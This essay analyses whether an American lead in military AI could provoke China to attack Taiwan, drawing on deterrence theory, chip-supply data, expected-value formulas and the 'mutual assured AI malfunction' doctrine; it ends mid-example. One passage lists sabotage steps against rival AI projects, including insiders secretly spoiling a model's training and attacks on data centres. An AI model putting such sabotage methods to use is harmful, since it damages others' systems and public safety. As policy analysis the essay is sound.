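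Submarines are harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines make very little noise. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite searches for wakes. But an attacker would have to find all the submarines at once, since a single survivor could destroy several cities. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

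China's submarines are probably more exposed than American ones because they have to pass through known chokepoints to reach the open ocean. Soviet submarines had to do the same, and the US Navy was quite good at tracking them from the 1960s to the 1980s. But Horowitz thinks watching the chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics. Chinese submarines can also stay close to home, where China can use its own underwater sensors to protect them.

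Twenty-year forecasts assume that research continues at roughly its present speed. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old speed, and submarines designed to serve for decades could be obsolete before the last of them went to sea. This is an illustration, not a prediction, and Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

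### The case for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a large AI lead could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible in principle, but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. But most of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from skilled mental work, such as design, testing and paperwork. If AI did that work and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would win the contest.

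Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s the leading country could afford dense networks of radar satellites to find launchers and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

His argument requires the leader to keep these savings to itself for years. If Chinese AI stays only months behind, China's missiles will become cheaper too. China would also have time to respond, because it could watch thousands of satellites and interceptors go into orbit. Fearon expects China to find ways around missile defences, for example with missiles that change course unpredictably or, in an extreme case, by smuggling nuclear devices into the United States. Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence.

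A cyberattack on China's command network would be less visible. Rodriguez, summarising the interview, calls this perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because bombs cannot reach a command bunker 700 metres underground but malware might cut its link to the missiles. A country can defend itself fairly simply by isolating its nuclear systems from other networks and using codes printed on paper. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

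How certain would an attacker need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for this. Suppose a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π, failure brings damage D, and the attacker pays a cost I in either case. Striking is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with an even chance of success would need a prize worth 102, more than the damage it would suffer if it failed. With a 95 per cent chance, a prize worth about 6 would be enough. On this reasoning, AI could make a first strike much more tempting even if success remained uncertain.

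Nobody could know π, though. A first strike involves thousands of steps that must all work, and no country can rehearse it against the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A reliable disarming strike therefore looks unlikely for now, and current US targeting software is far from making one possible.

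### What China would do if it doubted its deterrent

China's leaders could still fear losing their deterrent. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn that a state could attack because it wrongly believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Horowitz observes that people tend to overrate a new technology in its early years. He mainly worries that armed forces will trust their own systems too much, but Chinese planners could also overrate American systems. Their fear might then peak well before those systems worked.

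The fear would also be hard to dispel, because China cannot see how good American software is. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might not notice a breakthrough in interpreting data the United States already collects. China could not rule out such a breakthrough, so it might worry even if none had happened.

China would have cheaper and more direct responses to this fear than attacking Taiwan. It could build more missiles, hide them better, or put them on higher alert. One of Fearon's correspondents suggests that it could even station missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, which is inland and beyond the reach of the US Navy. Fearon expects countermeasures to be the usual reaction. Pimpale agrees that they would work at first, but thinks a country behind in AI would eventually be unable to afford them.

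Some of these responses would make a crisis more dangerous. Horowitz argues that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Fear of losing very quickly could also push a state to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or to let local commanders decide when to fire. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes how nuclear powers in this position would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A US lead that threatened China's deterrent would therefore do more to turn a crisis over Taiwan into a nuclear war than to make China start the crisis.

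### If leaders expect superintelligence

If Chinese leaders believe the United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, they might fear that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no rival could resist it, even one with nuclear weapons. China would then suffer all three of its possible losses at once and might never recover from any of them.

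As in Fearon's bargaining model, the speed of the shift in power matters. According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits grow gradually, but attacking may seem less harmful than waiting if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to make this fear a source of stability. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so each would sabotage any project that came close. Because every government knows this, all should be deterred from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

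They set out the possible sabotage as a series of steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or the conflict widens into a general war.

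Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They think a country could not easily escape the threat by putting its computers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. If MAIM works, China has little reason to invade Taiwan over superintelligence, because it would get more from hacking a data centre in the United States, at much lower risk. But sabotage has to come early. Pimpale warns that once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the models that matter. China might therefore have to act before it had good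 evidence of what an American laboratory was building, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats the same threat as a reason not to race at all. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, the paper argues, China has a strong reason to stop the American project, by force if necessary. It might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping that Washington would not respond with a full nuclear strike.

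According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no race to win.
- Washington might hide its progress, which would be very hard for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips.
- China might believe it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time to make its AI safe.

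The United States cannot keep its lead if Chinese spies can steal American models, but stopping the theft would give China more reason to attack.

This critique applies to people who promise lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The critique applies much less to someone who only wants better drones and targeting software to defend Taiwan, because that goal doesn't depend on AI cancelling China's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally. Beijing may find that distinction harder to trust, since the same companies that sell AI to the Pentagon say they are trying to build superintelligence.

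Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count war as one of three dangers in an AI race, along with the rival winning and humanity losing control of the AI. But they doubt that either the United States or China would start a preventive war. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless.

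The first of these reasons may not last. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes it harder for Beijing to assume that Washington thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Rendall and colleagues also allow that if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, the other might risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

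Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is racing to build superintelligence. Its government does not talk or act in public as if it were. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Even allowing for Beijing's secrecy, a leadership that thought the United States was about to gain permanent control over it would probably be trying much harder to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

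## Whether attacking Taiwan would stop the shift, and at what cost

Chinese leaders who expected to fall behind the United States could have two aims in attacking Taiwan. They might want to seize the island before better American weapons could prevent it, or to slow American AI by cutting off its supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan.

If China's leaders want the island, a successful invasion is enough, because China would hold what it had feared losing even if American AI kept improving. To slow American AI, they would not have to conquer Taiwan, because bombing its factories or stopping its ships would also cut off the chips. But the loss would have to hurt the United States for years, and more than it hurt China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing could come to see an attack as its best chance of achieving both aims at once.

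### Taking the island before it is too late

China's armed forces have been growing stronger for two decades. In *Deterrence Gap*, a US Army War College study, McKinney and Harris (2024) argue that this trend will reverse because the United States and its partners will, given enough time, find answers to many of China's advantages. Many American analysts expect an invasion to become more likely as China's forces improve, but McKinney and Harris consider a reversal more dangerous, because a government that expects its best chance to pass has a reason to attack before it does.

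McKinney updated the argument in an introduction to *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck, 2025). Japan is doubling its defence spending and investing in weapons that can strike back at an attacker, and American alliances in the region may tighten. But US forces will not widely receive the equipment meant to overcome China's defences until the 2030s. In McKinney's view, these programmes do nothing for Taiwan in the 2020s and raise the risk in the meantime. In the earlier worked example, attacking was the better choice during this interval between announcement and delivery. AI is only one part of what the United States and its allies are preparing.

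China's forces are improving too. Moore writes in *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard* that most Chinese and Western observers consider the Chinese military unready for a full-scale invasion, so Xi has a reason to wait. Each year of delay gives China more ships and better-trained crews, and US forces more drones and better software. China loses its chance by waiting only if the American improvements outweigh its own, and what analysts know about fielded systems suggests that the gap between the two militaries is shrinking.

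Beijing also has to believe it could win today. According to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027* (2026), US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure in an amphibious assault, especially if the United States intervened. Leaders who see that risk have less of an opportunity to lose by waiting.

### Attacking Taiwan to cut off American chips

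The argument that China could slow American AI by attacking Taiwan begins with the narrow American lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated the lead at a few months in August 2025 and thought it rested largely on better chips. American companies such as Nvidia design those chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful ones, mostly in Taiwan. Even chips from its first Arizona factory had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished unit.

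American companies still depend heavily on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there. OpenAI also chose TSMC to manufacture Jalapeño, the first AI chip it helped design for its own use.

China now has less to lose from a war that stops Taiwan's chip production. For years analysts called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", because such a war would hurt China too. American export controls have since cut China off from the best of those chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote the head of Huawei's cloud business, who said in 2024 that nobody could deny China's computing power was limited, and they report that a chip shortage forced the AI company DeepSeek to delay a model. McKinney and Harris wrote of China's access to Taiwanese chips that "Soon, nothing will be left to take away." They think Washington should have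 kept China dependent on Taiwan for as long as possible, because preventing a war matters more than winning a technological competition.

That part of the argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because approved Chinese customers can buy Nvidia's H200 chips and smugglers bring in others. TSMC makes these chips, so in a war China would lose a supply it has partly regained. But that supply is small compared with what American companies buy, and the US government could cut it off again.

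TSMC's new American factories will gradually reduce the damage an attack on Taiwan would do, so a Chinese government that wanted to slow the United States this way would do better to act before about 2030.

Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, doubts that chips drive Beijing's thinking. The Communist Party treats unification as part of the country's "great rejuvenation", and Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. Hsiao also notes that Chinese regulators are considering limits on chips made abroad, and argues that weaning Chinese companies off those chips would make little sense if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories.

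The regulators' plan is good evidence against China invading to obtain TSMC's chips, but not against it invading to deny them to the United States. A country that can manage without Taiwan's factories loses less if a war destroys them, so Hsiao's evidence supports Powers-Riggs and Bresnick on this point. Hsiao's point about motives is harder to answer, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick largely accept it.

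### How far the Arizona factories have come

When Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, TSMC had committed $165 billion to the United States and had one factory producing chips there. James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026) reports that the total had reached $265 billion by July 2026. The latest increase will pay for at least four more factories and for advanced packaging, the step that has kept American production tied to Taiwan. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* describes plans for a research centre and anywhere from six to more than ten factories.

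Construction dates matter more here than the sums. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes the state of the first four factories in July, and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) adds the news from December. The nanometre sizes name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

| Arizona factory | Progress |
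|---|---|
| First | Increasing production of 4-nanometre chips |
| Second | Equipment due in late 2026, large-scale production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Ground broken on 4 December 2026, no public production date |

If the third factory takes as long as the second to go from receiving its equipment to producing in volume, it will start around mid-2028. Arizona will also stay behind Taiwan in technology for some time. McKinney and Harris reported that TSMC planned to introduce 2-nanometre chips in 2026 and 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, so the second Arizona factory will open with an older generation.

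Forecasts of when this will make a real difference vary. In 2025, Moore expected TSMC's foreign plants to reduce the effect of a disruption considerably within two or three years. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao is more sceptical and cites shortages of labour and water. The AI industry's growth is another reason for doubt, because American companies could buy more chips from Arizona each year and still need as many from Taiwan as before.

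American dependence on Taiwan will probably fall factory by factory, so this window has no single end date. A gradual decline gives Beijing less reason to hurry than a sudden one would.

### What the United States would lose

A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would do enormous harm to the AI industry everywhere, but it is much less clear that China would gain an advantage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay whose author disclaims expertise on China, cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far more pessimistic one in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The author suspects that the United States could still keep much of its advantage in computing power, because it would have TSMC's Arizona factories and Intel's, and would almost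 certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling.

Stopping the supply of new chips would also leave the existing ones running. Suppose the United States has ten times as much AI computing power as China, and a war stops American growth while China's computing power keeps doubling every year. After 20 months, China would have about 3.2 times as much as it started with, and the United States would still have roughly three times as much as China. These illustrative figures favour China, because American production would not fall to zero and a war would almost certainly harm Chinese production too. If the disruption lasted five years instead of 20 months, China would overtake the United States on the same assumptions. The value of an attack to Beijing therefore depends heavily on how long the disruption lasts, which nobody can know beforehand.

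The effect on the American military lead would be smaller and slower. US forces would fight the war with the drones, missiles and targeting networks they already had. A chip shortage would mainly delay the training of later commercial models, which the armed forces would need more years to turn into weapons. Washington could also give the Pentagon priority for the remaining chips. Cutting off the supply would therefore not help a Chinese fleet cross the strait, though it might slow the growth of the American lead in the 2030s.

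China might try to capture Taiwan's chip factories and use them. McKinney and Harris quote Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese think tank overseen by the government's economic planning agency, who said that China must "seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Chinese censors removed the remark. Taiwan's intelligence chief said in 2022 that the island had no plans to destroy the plants in a war, because China could not run them anyway. McKinney and Harris find that complacent. They note that a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip engineers had already gone to work in China, and that Beijing could bribe or coerce others. In their view, the factories that were supposed to deter an attack now give China a reason for one, because it may decide to seize them if it can neither make nor buy the chips it needs.

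They are right that Chinese leaders could believe this, but it would be a poor basis for an invasion. Taiwan's chip factories need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, and the countries that supply them would probably stop. According to the forum essay, much of the industry would not survive the fighting, and China would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's staff afterwards. China would then lose access to Taiwan's chips along with everyone else.

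### Other ways for China to respond

China could respond to a growing American lead in ways that are less risky than an invasion. The table compares the possible gains and risks of each.

| Response | What it could achieve | Cost and main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Control of Taiwan, and probably a long halt in chip production | Heavy losses, possible nuclear war, high chance of failure |
| Blockade | Pressure on Taiwan to negotiate, and no chip exports while it lasts | Damage to China's own trade, war if US ships break through |
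| Cyber attack on US transport | Delay of days in moving US forces | Retaliation, and the attacker uses up hidden access |
| Sabotage of AI projects | Delay to particular models | Retaliation if discovered, uncertain results |
| Rare-earth controls | Shortages in American industry | Buyers find other suppliers |
| Better Chinese chips and military AI | A smaller lead, perhaps permanently | High spending and years of work |
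| More nuclear weapons | Greater safety from a first strike | An arms race |

Short of invading, China could gain the most from a blockade. Defense One (2026) describes a simulation for American lawmakers in which Chinese moves effectively quarantined Taiwan. The officials in the scenario could not tell whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. That confusion would help China, which could tighten the blockade or call it off depending on how Washington reacted. The forum essay suggests a blockade might even get China more chips, if the United States agreed to loosen export controls as part of a settlement. But a blockade would give Taiwan and its partners time to respond, and Taiwan might refuse to give in. It would also interrupt some of China's own most important shipping routes.

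The participants in that simulation also learned that suspected Chinese hackers were attacking American ports, freight railways and airports. Some of the attacks caused immediate disruption, and others seemed designed to keep access for later. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game in which the American team spread its defences over ten kinds of target, five in ordinary transport and five in the AI systems that increasingly run it. The Chinese team concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept moving. This is weak evidence about a real attack, because a game's designers decide how much damage an attack can do. Still, a delay of that length could matter if an invasion fleet were already at sea, but it would hardly affect an American programme that takes years. Preventive cyber attacks on transport therefore make much more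 sense as part of an invasion than as a substitute for one.

Sabotaging AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, would do little about drones and software already in service and could provoke an attack on China's own data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees a real danger to stability when either country thinks the other is close to superintelligence, and prefers mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

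China has already used its control of rare earths, the metals that go into the powerful magnets in electric motors. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick called its 2025 export controls on these metals and magnets unprecedented and took them as a sign that Beijing was more willing to escalate. Drones and missiles use such magnets, so a long embargo could slow production of the hardware that American military AI needs. The two also write that China's economic leverage may shrink with time. This gives Beijing another advantage that it may want to use soon, at far less risk than a landing on Taiwan.

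Most of China's effort goes into catching up. McKinney and Harris expected Chinese engineers to move from 7-nanometre chips to roughly 5-nanometre ones using the machines they already had, and to make enough of them for military and other special purposes. Going further would require China to recreate the whole supply chain for the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. They thought this could take until the end of the decade or longer, and considered it plausible that China would then catch up.

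In a 2022 report that McKinney and Harris quote, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai came to a similar conclusion. They wrote that American pressure would give the United States a few years to get ahead, but would also force China to build a stronger industry of its own. Chinese leaders who believe this have less reason to fight, because they expect the American lead to be temporary. They also have less reason if military AI can run on chips that China can make.

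Building more nuclear weapons would address China's fear of a disarming strike and might make the United States more reluctant to fight for Taiwan. Like most of the other measures in the table, it would not give China control of the island. Attacking Taiwan is one of the worst options if the Chinese government's main fear is American AI, but the alternatives are much weaker if its main fear is losing Taiwan.

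### What the 2027 date means

Discussions of an invasion often mention 2027, the hundredth anniversary of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. Xi has ordered them to be capable of invading Taiwan by then. The order doesn't mean he has decided to attack, because China would want forces able to take Taiwan even if it only intended to threaten the island.

American officers use the date in much the same way. In October 2026 a questioner asked General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army's forces in the Pacific, whether the Davidson window was still relevant. According to ChinaTechNews, Clark said it was but explained that 2027 is the Army's deadline to be prepared, not a forecast of war. Clark was Admiral Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony that gave the window its name. The Army has been moving soldiers and supplies through the islands of the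 western Pacific to meet the deadline, and it intends to continue after 2027.

The intelligence agencies' assessment of March 2026, the most direct official statement about Chinese intentions, concluded that Chinese leaders were not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It also concluded that they would prefer to gain control of the island without a war, but were still developing forces that could take it if ordered to. Intelligence agencies can miss a decision made by a few people in private, and Xi could change his mind in a crisis. Even so, the assessment makes it hard to argue that American progress in AI up to early 2026 had persuaded Beijing to set a date.

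Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to several political events that fall close together. The Communist Party's next congress, in late 2027, could be Xi's last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028, and Taiwan's voters might re-elect a president whom Beijing calls a "peace destroyer". Any of these events could produce a crisis, whatever happens with AI.

### Why the constraints on Beijing have weakened

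McKinney and Harris are far more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In January 2024 they judged, with moderate confidence, that an invasion within ten years was likely. In American military usage, "likely" means a probability of 51 to 80 per cent, and they put their estimate towards the top of that range. Few specialists agreed. In a 2022 survey of 64 experts that McKinney cites, fewer than a tenth thought China would use force by 2027.

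They start from the fact that China has wanted Taiwan since 1949 but has never taken it, which they explain by two kinds of obstacle. *Constraints* are outside forces that would have made an invasion fail. *Restraints* are reasons for China to prefer waiting even if it could win.

McKinney later listed many of both that have since disappeared. The American treaty with Taiwan lasted from 1955 to 1979, Taiwan's air force controlled the sky over the strait until about 2003, and the US Navy dominated the surrounding seas until about 2014. Among the restraints, growing trade with Taiwan and the United States gave China a reason to keep the peace until about 2016. McKinney dates the end of the silicon shield to 2022, when Washington imposed its most important chip controls.

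*Deterrence Gap* completes its case with four more recent trends. The "One China" formulas that once let Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement have eroded. China's economy is growing more slowly. China is also losing access to advanced chips while the United States builds its own chip factories. Finally, China's best military opportunity may pass.

McKinney and Harris expect the Party to rely more on nationalism as growth slows, because it has long based its right to rule on rising prosperity. They doubt that it would start a war merely to distract people from economic trouble, since it could buy off or repress its opponents. They agree with Fravel's finding that unrest at home has usually made Beijing more willing to compromise. But they think public opinion no longer holds the Party back. Only 7 per cent of mainland respondents supported unification by force in a 2013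 survey, compared with 53 per cent in a 2019 survey and 55 per cent in one from 2020–21. The true increase could be smaller, because different researchers used different methods and people in China may hesitate to tell a stranger that they oppose their government's position.

This account explains well why China did not invade in 1960 or 1990, but it explains less well why China would invade now, because removing an obstacle does not create a reason to hurry. Most of the lost constraints also reflect China's growing strength, while the preventive argument requires that China be in decline. Only the new American factories and the closing military window give Beijing a reason to prefer this decade to the next. A Chinese government that still expected its position to improve could decide to wait for the remaining obstacles to disappear.

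### What an attack could cost China

The cost of a failed invasion sets a limit on how much a fear of falling behind can matter. Suppose a successful invasion would be worth V to Chinese leaders after they subtract the cost of the fighting, a failed one would cost them L, and leaving things as they are is worth W. They gain by invading only if their chance of success is greater than

(W + L) / (V + L)

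If victory is worth 100 (V), the harm from failure is 100 (L) and waiting is worth 40 (W), China's leaders need a chance of success above 70 per cent to justify attacking. If a growing American lead cuts the value of waiting to 20, they need a chance above 60 per cent. But if the harm from failure is 300, because it might bring down the Party or lead to nuclear war, the same change lowers the required chance only from 85 to 80 per cent. An expected loss of power therefore makes less difference to the decision when defeat would be worse.

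The cost of war matters less in Fearon's model than in the formula here, because in his model it also lowers the value of waiting. The formula takes that value as given. The formula fits Beijing's position better if the present arrangement over Taiwan would continue in some form than if Washington would use its lead to undo that arrangement.

Nuclear war is the largest possible cost. The Heritage Foundation ran an exercise called Azure Dragon, in which intense conventional fighting between the United States and China over Taiwan could lead to a limited nuclear war. The use of nuclear weapons in the region did not automatically lead to all-out nuclear war, but the conditions that kept it limited were fragile. Heritage then tested the result by running simulations with a language model trained on data from the exercise. These simulations show what follows from the exercise's assumptions but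 are not independent evidence for them.

China would also suffer economically, even if it won. US intelligence agencies have warned that a conflict could interrupt the chip supply, disrupt world trade and impose large costs on the United States even if American forces stayed out. China trades on a similar scale and would be next to the fighting. Analysts disagree about whether its current economic weakness makes it more cautious. Moore thinks it gives Xi a reason to be careful. McKinney and Harris reply that the fear of losing future growth restrains a government less once that growth is already in doubt. Doubtful growth does make peace less rewarding, but a weaker economy is also less able to withstand sanctions and the loss of export markets.

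Xi has reason to be cautious because his military has almost no recent combat experience, and the purges that Jones and colleagues described have removed many of the officers who would plan and lead an invasion. Some of the damage is temporary, because new commanders learn their jobs and rebuild their staffs. If Xi expected his forces to recover, he would have a reason to wait, which could outweigh a moderate American gain from AI.

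### How much of the pressure comes from AI

Moore lists thirteen considerations that could affect when Xi acts and finds that eleven favour acting soon. Two of the eleven concern chips: Taiwan's industry is at its most valuable now, and China needs advanced chips more as sanctions tighten. Another two concern hypersonic missiles, in which Moore gives China a lead that the United States is working to close. The other seven concern politics and population:

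- The people of Taiwan feel less and less Chinese. By 2022 about 61 per cent considered themselves only Taiwanese, and 3.6 per cent only Chinese.
- China's population is ageing, so it will have fewer people of military age.
- American support for Taiwan is growing.
- US and Taiwanese forces do not yet train together in large exercises, but they may do so later.
- Relations between China and the United States are already poor, so a war would cost Beijing less goodwill.
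- Xi sees American intentions as increasingly hostile.
- Taiwan's voters chose a president in 2024 from the party that Beijing associates with independence.

None of the thirteen factors is an American lead in military AI. Moore concludes that an invasion is likely within one to three years, but that does not follow from the count. Several of the eleven overlap, some describe the present situation rather than a trend, and the two that favour waiting, military readiness and the economy, could matter more than all the others together. The list is more useful as a record of the other pressures on Beijing, nearly all of which would remain if Washington gave up its entire lead in military AI.

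*Deterrence Gap* gives a similar picture. Two of its four trends, the erosion of the One China formulas and slower growth, have little to do with AI. The other two involve AI more directly. Washington imposed the chip controls largely to hold back Chinese AI, and American military modernisation includes AI along with ships, missiles and alliances. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who make the strongest case that AI raises the risk, still rank AI below politics. They also suspect that Beijing may think American predictions about AGI are exaggerated.

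The forum essay goes further and argues that China could attack before either government takes advanced AI very seriously. The war would then shape the AI race by destroying chip factories or by convincing both governments that AI was a military priority. In that case, American investment in military AI would have done little to cause the war, although drones and software already delivered could still affect who won.

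## How the same lead can deter and provoke

Supporters of an American lead expect the drones and software that US forces already have to deter Chinese leaders. Critics fear that China will hurry to attack before the next drones and software arrive. The two sides often don't address each other's arguments, because one is describing current US strength and the other how much that strength is about to grow.

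### The case for deterrence

Admiral Paparo argued at a defence forum in California in December 2026 that American military strength deters China from using its forces but not from building them up. Altman quotes him as calling the build-up "undeterrable", because Beijing will keep buying weapons for as long as it can afford them. But Paparo said the United States can invest in overmatch, or military superiority, and that this superiority is deterring China from "violent actions against Taiwan".

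Pete Hegseth applies similar thinking to AI in a January strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade and wants US forces to build on the lead he believes they already have. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and orders seven projects to set the pace. One will develop AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to striking targets. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, Project Grant, is meant to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which seems to mean pressing a rival and measuring how it reacts.

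Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in a June 2026 essay that AI is likely to become the main source of military and economic power. He writes that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and AI defences, denies chips to adversaries, and admits any country that meets its standards.

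Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the previous month, describes a hopeful scenario for 2028 in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In that scenario, the paper states, "The United States' overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression." Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies that it wants Washington to restrict.

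Together, these advocates rely on five premises:

1. AI gives a large military advantage to the country that leads in it.
2. The United States can turn better AI models into better armed forces.
3. Chinese leaders can see enough of the American advantage to lower their estimate of their own chances.
4. Chinese leaders who expect to lose a war over Taiwan will not start one.
5. They can live with the consequences of not starting one.

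People on the advocates' side disagree about how quickly models turn into military strength. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new ability in targeting or drone swarming within weeks. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, puts the American lead in models at three to seven months and calls it "effectively meaningless" for war, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Replicator's missed deadline fits the slower estimate better, though cyber operations may be an exception.

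Paparo's account also suggests that if overmatch restrains Beijing, it does so less than it used to. He said that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in eighteen months, and that Chinese confidence is increasing. By his figures, China had 274 satellites in 2021 and has over 1,200 now.

The advocates pay least attention to what China would suffer by waiting. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the democracies' strategy to promote democracy. The Communist Party could lose power by accepting that offer, so it gives China little reason to wait. Anthropic also says democracies need a lead to "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states". In Fearon's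 model, the declining state fights to avoid having to accept terms that favour its rival.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a more reassuring view of the same leverage. The Cipher Brief reports that the US and China agreed in May 2026 to work on keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and that Bessent said at the time that China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". A lead may therefore bring some agreements that help both countries, though an agreement on Taiwan would be much harder to reach.

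### Level and change

The historian Ferguson (2026) clearly states the critics' reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He expects the United States to reach AGI before China, so he thinks Beijing's insecurity is rational. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. He estimates that it gave the United States a lead of at least six months over China. He thinks China may be considering "getting its retaliation in first", most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC.

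Ferguson compares this period to America's atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The comparison partly counts against him, because Moscow did not start a war to escape that monopoly.

Paparo and Ferguson are describing different quantities. Deterrence depends on the military balance when Chinese leaders decide whether to attack, while the motive for a preventive attack depends on how they expect that balance to change. A country can be strong enough to deter an attack today and still give its rival good reason to worry that an attack would be less likely to succeed later. It is more dangerous for a country to be too weak to deter an attack today but about to fix that weakness.

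### A worked example

Suppose Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 and the status quo at 0, and a war would do them harm of 60 on the same scale whether they won or lost. If their chance of winning is p, an attack is worth 100p − 60, so they gain by attacking only if p is above 0.6.

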